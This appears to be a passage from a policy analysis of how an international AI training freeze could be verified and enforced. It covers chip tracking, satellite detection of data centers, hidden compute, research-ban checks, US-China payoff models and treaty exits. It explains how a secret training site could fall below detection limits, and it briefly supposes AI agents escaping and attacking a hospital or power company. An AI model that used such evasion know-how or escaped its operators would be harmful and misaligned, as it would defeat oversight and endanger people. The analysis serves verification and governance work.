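New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In a brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do (United Nations, 2025).

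Inspectors would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until a monitored data center installed it. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chip-making equipment go anywhere else. If the coalition could not track a factory's output, it would halt production there. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today because there are so few factories to watch.

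The record of export controls is less encouraging. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. A treaty should work better, because both governments would register chips and inspect factories, whereas China has little reason to help enforce American export controls. Even so, the estimate shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can be smuggled when tracking is weak.

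Tracking would also become less reliable if dangerous models needed fewer or simpler chips. A small theft during transport would then matter more, and a secret factory might become possible. Building a factory for frontier chips is now too large and complex a project to keep secret. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even a simpler factory would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

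### Finding chips that nobody has declared

About 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide, according to the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch has identified the facilities that hold about 3 million of them (15%). The other 85% are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch looked only for very large sites and used public sources.

Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. This doesn't show where the chips are, but a government could require the owners to disclose their location. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China's total and 3.4 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, not as evidence that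 one exists.

A million H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three days. But they would draw around 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so a single site housing them would be very hard to miss. Frontier developers are moving toward sites of this size. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

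Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The main clue is cooling. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

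The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public study, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program found every data center above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Satellites also help check what companies declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found differences between what companies announced and the construction visible from above, including in Memphis, Tennessee.

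Electricity records can help too, but the local utility has to share them. A constant 10-megawatt load stands out, though paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centers use more than 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate that probably missed some. That is few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The same estimate found that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, which is what a 100-chip site uses, but so do millions of ordinary businesses.

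These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Informants and intelligence agencies might still find them, but public information doesn't show how often.

If inspectors missed just 1% of the chips that Plan A projects for 2029, the missing chips would equal about 2.8 million H100s. Astral Codex Ten puts the missing share at 1.5% and reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the danger would grow during the 2030s, because Plan A makes new algorithms public even when it forbids companies to use them. A secret project could adopt the banned algorithms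 almost immediately and might reach superintelligence within a week. This objection applies mainly to the years after the initial pause, when both compute and unused algorithms would have accumulated.

### How a visible site becomes a hidden one

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and a secret project has 90 days to train it. If the trend continues, the site needed to do this will get much smaller each year.

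| Years from now | Training compute | H100s needed | Power | What the site resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | A large data center |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 11,000 | 11 MW | A data center just above the satellite limit |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,600 | 3.6 MW | A site below the limit |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | A building with the cooling of a hospital or hotel |
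| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 130 | 0.13 MW | Little more than a shipping container |

After two years, satellites would probably miss the site, even though the model trained there would be just as dangerous. More efficient chips would shrink the site further. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

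A training run at the draft agreement's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be too small for satellites to detect. About 320 H100s could complete it in 90 days, using roughly a third of a megawatt. Enforcing the agreement therefore depends on finding the chips through sales records, declarations and informants. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Breaking that limit in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, which would be far easier to spot. But the higher limit lets developers use a thousand times as much compute on each model, so it might allow the models the freeze is meant to prevent.

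Home computers and phones are not yet a practical way around chip controls. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. That share would fall as training methods improved.

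Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that waiting could make it much weaker. That risk is a strong argument for preparing inspections early. Falling compute needs are also one reason the agreement restricts research as well as training.

### Checking a ban on research

Slower research would give inspectors more time. If compute needs fell by a factor of 1.3 each year instead of 3, the site in the example would stay above the satellite limit for about four and a half years instead of one. But a ban on research is harder to enforce than a ban on large training runs, because experiments need far fewer chips.

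*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had created about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the draft agreement lets anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so secret researchers would eventually want a bigger cluster to test their ideas.

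Inspectors could catch some secret research projects by reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips. A method that nobody had published or declared before the ban would suggest that someone had been doing prohibited research. This review can't catch a project that also trains its models on secret chips, but it keeps anyone from using its results on the largest clusters.

Scher lists 28 measures in four groups. A few of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, support compliance without checking it.

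| What the measures address | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, interviews, intelligence gathering, search warrants | A small project leaves few traces |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans | It is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to |
| Known chips | 5 | Review of training code, scanning of models' work for banned research | Undeclared chips escape the check |
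| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for models that can do AI research | Companies may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find secret projects. They need no new technology, and relatively few people, perhaps tens of thousands, can do this research. One model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who reports a secret government project would need more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

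Other ways to detect a hidden run have precedents of mixed value. American nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a precedent for resident auditors at AI companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no country has ever done so. Lie detectors are unreliable, though a suspicious result might prompt further investigation.

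Making the research illegal would discourage many people even if inspectors rarely caught anyone. Scher informally guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Law-abiding companies and investors would probably leave the field. A government that wanted to continue in secret could protect its researchers from prosecution, so the ban would deter it much less.

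Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, especially once AI models can do most AI research themselves. A human researcher might talk to an inspector or defect, but a model is unlikely to, and its operators can run as many copies as their chips allow. In late 2026, models already do a growing share of the leading developers' research, so a ban adopted now would immediately face part of this problem. Scher is uncertain overall about how easily countries could verify such a ban.

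The checks could also do harm. A government could use software for monitoring researchers to suppress critics or legitimate science, and badly written rules could stop harmless work. Automated reviews that show a person only suspected violations would be less intrusive, but the reviewing model might be unreliable and would have to withstand attempts to trick it.

### Checking conduct rules across borders

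Countries could instead agree that developers must test their models, protect the weights and report accidents. A government would then need to know how well a foreign company had done each of these things, which satellites can't show. Its inspectors would have to work inside a rival country, with much of the access that evaluators are only now beginning to receive at American companies.

| Claim to check | Evidence needed | Could another country check it without cooperation? |
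|---|---|---|
| No large undeclared data centers exist | Satellite images, chip sales, intelligence | Partly |
| Declared chips are not training a new model | Inspectors and monitoring equipment on site | No |
| Nobody is doing banned research | Interviews, code reviews, informants | Rarely |
| The developer tested a model properly | The model, test records and expert judgement | Only partly, after public release |
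| The model's weights are secure | A detailed security inspection | No |
| The developer reported every serious accident | Internal logs | Sometimes, if victims are abroad |

Public models are the easiest to check, because any country can test a model that its citizens can use, and the European Union can demand documents from a foreign company that sells there. Neither method works well for a model that a foreign developer uses only internally. A company might also refuse to show a rival's inspectors its security systems, since that information could help the rival steal the model's weights. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as a good test.

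IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. Joint work on tests and monitoring devices could support either a training freeze or binding rules, and would let governments find out which checks work before relying on them.

Conduct rules can withstand more mistakes by inspectors than a freeze can. If ten companies have to secure their models and inspectors miss a violation at one, the other nine are still harder to steal from. Under a freeze, one undetected project could train the model that everyone else has agreed not to build. A freeze therefore needs a more complete search for hidden chips, even though each violation is easier to define.

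## What happens if one country holds back and another does not?

Inspectors can report violations of an agreement, but they can't give a country a reason to comply. Before joining a freeze, a government will ask what it would lose if its rival continued the restricted work, openly or in secret. The United States and China matter most here because they have the most capable models.

### Why two countries may race when neither wants to

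*Agreements Have a Clock* describes two countries that each choose whether to pause or continue capability research. In the table, the first number in each pair is country A's payoff and the second is country B's. Higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If country B pauses, country A gets a payoff of 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. Whatever B does, A does better by advancing, which makes pausing a dominated choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both countries advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

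Each country's payoff counts its survival as 1 and full control over advanced AI as 4. A country that advances alone gets all the control; otherwise the two share it equally. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

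Gan chose these values for illustration, and the value of control largely decides the result. If control were worth 1 instead of 4, A would do better by pausing whatever B did. If B paused, A would get 1.15 by pausing and 0.8 by advancing. If B advanced, A would get 0.6 by pausing and 0.1 by advancing. A government that mainly fears a shared catastrophe may therefore have reason to pause even alone, while one that expects the winner to dominate the world does not. President Trump appears to hold the second view. He said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

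With the original payoffs, a pause can last if a country that cheats is likely to be caught early enough. Suppose the other country restarts its own program when it discovers the cheating, so that both end up racing for 1.0. If q is the chance of discovery in time, secretly advancing is worth

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q

Cheating has a lower expected payoff than the 2.5 from complying if the chance of detection, q, is above about 32%. Inspectors could therefore miss two out of three violations and cheating would still be worse than complying. But a government that expects a successful violation to be disastrous would want to pay for much better detection. Even with good inspections, countries that don't trust each other may race because each expects the other to.

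### How far behind are Chinese models?

How early is early enough depends on how quickly the trailing country could catch up. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compared benchmark scores and put the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Epoch published its estimate a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, which may partly explain the difference.

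Neither figure directly measures the gap between the countries. Some Chinese companies keep their best models' weights private, so the gap could be smaller than these comparisons suggest, but it could also be larger because the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead overall, and Lifland and colleagues estimate a lead of four to eight months.

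The gap in compute also matters, because a country with similar models but fewer chips will improve them more slowly. Anthropic says the democracies have a substantial lead in compute and credits it partly to American export controls. Anthropic lobbies for those controls, but few people dispute that Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips.

### How long would it take to catch a leader that stopped?

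A country six months behind would need more than six months to catch a halted leader if much of its progress came from copying, because it would have less left to copy as it got closer. Economists call this spread of knowledge diffusion. In AI, a company can copy by reading published research, stealing algorithms, or using distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

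Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and each month diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap. At first the follower gains nearly 17 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But its gains slow to about 10 points a month when the gap is 50 points, and to little more than 3.4 near the end, so catching up takes about 12 months.

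Gan's full model has the same pattern. Its follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops. But Gan took the lag and the catch-up time as inputs from Lifland and colleagues' estimates, then calculated the 81% as the share that would make them consistent. Nobody has measured the real share. If the true lag were four months and the catch-up time still 12, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's initial progress. With an eight-month lag, it would have to supply 58%.

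A follower that relies on its own research is much more dangerous to a leader that stops. If it were six months behind and had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, even without copying anything. The leader would have little time to discover what was happening and respond.

### Why a pause becomes harder to sustain

During an agreed pause, the gap between the two countries' models stays the same while their stocks of chips grow. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, where compute doubles every six months, two years of growth make the follower's own research four times as fast. A secret program that would need 12 months to catch the leader if it started when the pause began would need less than six if it started two years later.

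The response window is the time a country has to act between the start of a rival's secret advance and the point when that advance becomes decisive. As the window gets shorter, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. The next table shows what happens in Gan's example. If the countries abandoned the agreement and raced, each would get 1.0.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
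|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

Other assumptions give very different dates.

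| Change from the base case | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
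| The follower also has less and less time to answer cheating by the leader | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

Safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable. If the follower matches the leader's safety work, the chance of catastrophe under the agreement falls from 10% to about 7%, so both countries have more to lose by breaking it. Halving the cost of monitoring helps even more and could make an agreement possible between countries with equal compute. The 31.8 months in that row is close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. After that, a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

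Gan invented the value of control and the cost of monitoring, and assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The base case also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. It counts a follower that overtakes the paused leader as the winner, even though the leader would then restart and still finish takeoff first, in month 39.6. The example therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack.

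A more dangerous race can make a pause agreement harder to enforce. Gan elsewhere assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if one country develops AI at full speed, and under that assumption a race between two countries carries an 80% chance. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then do better to stay paused than to race, and the rival, knowing this, would have no reason to fear being caught. The leader's threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and at the usual monitoring cost the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

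If chips accumulate during a pause, a secret project can do more with them each year. That general point is more reliable than any of these dates. A treaty could slow this by limiting new chips as well as training. Without such limits, monitoring that is adequate when governments sign the treaty may be too slow two years later.

A joint pause could reduce risk much more than a pause by the leader alone, mainly because it can last longer. In the model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. But the leader can't safely pause alone for more than 12 months, while a joint pause can continue, and 24 months of joint pause lowers the chance to 7%. This result assumes that the first country to complete takeoff also ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defence.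 If the follower's development remained dangerous until it finished too, the chance after a 24-month joint pause would be 79%.

### Can slowing American companies make the world less safe?

A domestic speed-limit law has the same problem as a treaty that only one side obeys. Gan tested several rules for a leading country whose rival continues at full speed. The results depend heavily on whether the first country to finish ends the danger from the other.

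| Rule in the leading country | Worldwide risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Worldwide risk if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Safety research gets 25% of compute, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Capability research gets 5% of compute and safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
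| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |

If we ignore the rival, the risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the limit on newer models lowers it to 68%. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous, which gives an unregulated rival time to catch up. The rival then causes many more of the catastrophes. Holding research to a low, steady share of compute works much better because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

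This is a serious objection to waiting periods and risk ceilings, but only if finishing first protects everyone. In the last column, the ceiling makes no difference and the limit on newer models helps slightly. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The results are a reason for California's SB 27 to rely more on the research compute cap than on the waiting period.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Gan's model includes this effect, since the follower learns less from the leader when the gap between them is smaller. Even so, some rules still aren't worthwhile, because the follower keeps doing its own research.

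Gan's model treats copying as a smooth process, but a theft can transfer a whole AI model at once. Lifland and colleagues note that American companies can't yet protect their models against a foreign government's hackers. If the companies race ahead without better security, China could obtain the most dangerous models soon after they do. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Gan's results also support the emphasis on security. If the leader halved the rate of diffusion, its rival would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, a rough stand-in for stricter chip controls, would raise the time to only 13.3 months.

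A leading country can also cap compute for capability research more tightly than critics fear without losing its lead. In the model, a leader that steadily gives at least 0.86% of its compute to capability research always stays ahead, because it has so many more chips than its rival. Going that low would be reckless, since the leader would have almost no time to respond to a surprise, but the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose is far higher. Lifland and colleagues would let American companies speed up again if China got close, which is sensible only if the government can tell in advance that the gap is closing.

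### Would companies move abroad to avoid conduct rules?

Conduct rules are less vulnerable to a foreign rival because companies can obey most of them without stopping development. Some would be worthwhile whatever the rival did. A law requiring companies to secure their weights costs them money, but it also makes it harder for the rival to catch up, so a country has a reason to adopt it alone. Other rules, such as testing requirements, can delay a release. A month's delay costs the company sales, but its researchers can start on the next model in the meantime.

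A company might still move its research to a country with weaker rules. The best evidence comes from studies of pollution rules. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed studies of whether strict rules drove factories and jobs abroad. They found some losses, mostly in energy-intensive industries, but these were small compared with the effects of other influences on where companies invest. A frontier developer would also have to find power, staff and tens of thousands of chips in the new country, and the United States restricts where the most advanced chips can go. But software is much easier to move than a cement works, and a developer can rent a foreign data center without relocating its headquarters.

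A company can't escape a law like the EU AI Act by moving abroad, because the law applies to anyone who sells in the EU. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how companies often adopt European rules worldwide because the European market is too valuable to leave and running two versions of a product is expensive.

Italy's privacy regulator has acted against two AI developers, with different results. In March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The company added privacy notices and age checks and restored access within a month. In January 2025, the regulator acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which replied that it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. The regulator ordered a block, but anyone could still download the model's weights.

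A company will comply with a market's rules if selling there is worth more than the cost of obeying. Suppose a company makes $3 billion a year in profit in Europe. If Europe requires tests that cost $500 million, the company will run them. If Europe makes it stop training frontier models everywhere as a condition of access, the company might lose its place in an industry worth far more than $3 billion, and would probably leave Europe. Market access is therefore better suited to enforcing conduct rules than to enforcing a freeze.

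It also has little force over a Chinese company that earns most of its money at home, and none over a foreign government's secret project, which has no customers to lose.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

The White House has mostly treated a slowdown as a benefit to China. In September, Trump called slowdown efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press article *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). He is right that a long halt by the United States alone would risk its lead, and Lifland and colleagues agree that such a halt could last only about a year. That is a reason not to stop alone for too long, but not much of a reason to oppose a joint pause or a cap that leaves American companies ahead.

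Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead while negotiating. He believes it would be gravely dangerous for China to be ahead, so he wants the United States to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked for action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

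Chinese officials objected to a plan that asks China to cooperate on safety while denying it chips. To Beijing, this looks like an attempt to keep China permanently behind. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Castillo and Chan report that the state-run *Global Times* also dismissed Amodei's essay. Chinese commentators had been suspicious even before the essay. In July, some said that Washington wanted to talk about AI because it feared China was gaining the advantage, according to Asia Times (2026).

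China could still accept a fair agreement despite these reactions. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks, and that Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington that the technology must develop under human control. Xi has also proposed a global framework for governing AI. But none of these statements commits China to slowing down, and the minister also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold others back.

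Lifland would test China's intentions by having the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In the payoff table's terms, the pause would be evidence that the United States fears catastrophe more than it wants control. This is a reasonable use of a lead that would otherwise only bring dangerous AI sooner. But China could gain by negotiating slowly, since each month of talks would reduce the American lead.

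Amodei rejected a pause in November but may now be slightly more open to one. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he said in early December that a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted such an agreement could last. He preferred measures such as national rules, chip controls and limits on distillation.

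### Export controls as leverage

Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, testified to the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most significant factor within US control that could let China close the gap in AI. If that is right, export controls give the United States more time to slow down safely. They also make cheating easier to deter, since a country that is behind takes longer to catch up with fewer chips.

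But controls can make an agreement less attractive to China. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, if both countries expect the leader in a race to win 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating. A secret advance becomes more tempting, and the agreement lasts until month 10.8 instead of 18.9. A larger lead therefore gives the United States more time to respond but gives China less reason to comply.

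The United States could offer to relax its chip controls if China signed. This might be its most valuable offer, but more chips would also let China catch up faster if it later cheated. One solution would be to sell chips only to data centers that international inspectors monitor, so that China gained the commercial benefits without a stock of chips it could secretly use for training. So far policy has moved the other way. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its chip restrictions just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

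### What the Montreal Protocol did about outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known treaty that made staying out expensive. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. If only some countries had stopped making CFCs, factories could have moved to the others. The treaty therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its taking effect. It later restricted CFC exports to non-members and trade with them in products containing CFCs.

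In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that these trade limits were central to the treaty's success because, once most major markets had joined, a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Members also paid developing countries' extra costs through a fund and gave them ten more years to comply. China and India joined after members agreed to set up the fund. Eventually every country in the United Nations ratified the treaty, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals fell by about 99%.

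An AI treaty could ban members from selling chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing to countries outside it. This would be a powerful threat against most countries, because few companies make the necessary equipment. It would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips and has a huge domestic market, and useless against the United States if it refused to join. The United States and China would therefore have to agree first, and could then use the threat of trade bans to get other countries to join.

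CFCs were also much easier to give up than AI would be. Chemical companies soon had substitutes, and no country expected to gain military power by making more refrigerants. Even so, someone broke the ban. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public and the Chinese government acted. The ozone layer could tolerate the several years it took to detect and stop the violation, but a secret AI project might need only a few months to catch up.

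### How a country could leave

Governments are more willing to sign an agreement if they can leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys treaties on weapons and the environment and finds none with specific conditions that would end the whole treaty. Most instead explain how one country can leave. The treaties on nuclear proliferation and missile defence let a member withdraw if it explains which extraordinary events have forced it to. The United States used such a clause in December 2001 to give six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

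A treaty without an exit clause may still lose members. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can argue for leaving on the grounds that an unforeseen change in circumstances has transformed its obligations. A non-member suddenly becoming able to overtake the members might count as such a change. Countries can also disagree about whether an exit was valid. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise its withdrawal.

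Finke's paper recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI agreement. The fastest construction of a frontier data center took about that long, so members would have a chance to respond if a non-member began to catch up. Four months is short compared with most of the treaties in a sample of 86, but a longer wait could leave members bound while a non-member overtook them. Finke would combine the exit clause with a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

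Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other side can give notice on the same day and restart at the same time. But a country could prepare before it gives notice, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. Inspectors should therefore stay until the notice period ends, and the treaty should cover preparations such as stockpiling training data.

### The incident channel

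The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow down. After their September summit, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

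The plans became a little more ambitious in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi agreed to set "minimum guardrails". They also discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, which they would have to do before they could limit it.

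An incident channel can't reveal a secret training run, since a cheating government won't report itself. But it could help after an accident. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. The channel could also help with false alarms under a future treaty, which Gan's model leaves out. A government that saw suspicious activity could ask for an explanation and an inspection before restarting its own program. With a response window of only a few months, the two countries would need to agree in advance on how long to wait for an answer.
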